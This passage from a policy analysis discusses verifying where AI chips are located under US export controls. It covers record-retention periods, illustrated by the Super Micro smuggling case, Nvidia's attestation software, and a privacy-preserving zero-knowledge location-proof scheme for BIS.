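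Short retention limits what an intruder can steal and what a court can demand, but it also helps smugglers who go unnoticed until the records are deleted. In the Super Micro case, about ten months passed between the best-documented alleged shipments and the indictment. A 30-day limit would have erased any location records from the weeks of those shipments long before the indictment, while Nvidia's 365-day default would have preserved them. A better compromise is to delete the detailed readings after a month and keep the yes-or-no results, 60 per chip, for five years, which is how long US rules already require exporters to keep their transaction records.

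Nvidia's Trust Outpost software can already reduce disclosure during attestation. It stores the expected firmware values and certificate records on the customer's side, so the customer can check a GPU without sending Nvidia new evidence each time. A bank can rely on its own check of the GPUs it rents, but BIS could not rely on a check carried out by a suspected smuggler. The stored records may also miss a recent revocation.

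Cryptography could let the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) verify that a chip is in permitted territory without learning where in that territory it is. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, would time the chip's reply to a message and sign the result. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, which places it within a circle around the landmark. The operator would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. This proof would show that a trusted landmark had signed a recent result for a genuine, registered chip, and that the circle lay entirely within permitted territory. BIS would learn neither the chip's identity nor the landmark's.

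If the proofs were anonymous, one genuine chip could answer for a hundred missing ones, unless each proof included a tag calculated from the chip's secret key and the month. A chip would produce the same tag throughout a month, so BIS could spot duplicates, but an unrelated tag the next month, so BIS could not follow it over time. If a neocloud had registered 8,000 chips and sent 7,600 different tags, BIS would know that 400 were missing but would have to ask the neocloud which ones. Nvidia's current attestation would need a substantial redesign to support this, because it relies on certificates that identify each GPU. The landmark's operator would still see the reply's timing and IP address, and would therefore know roughly where the chip was.
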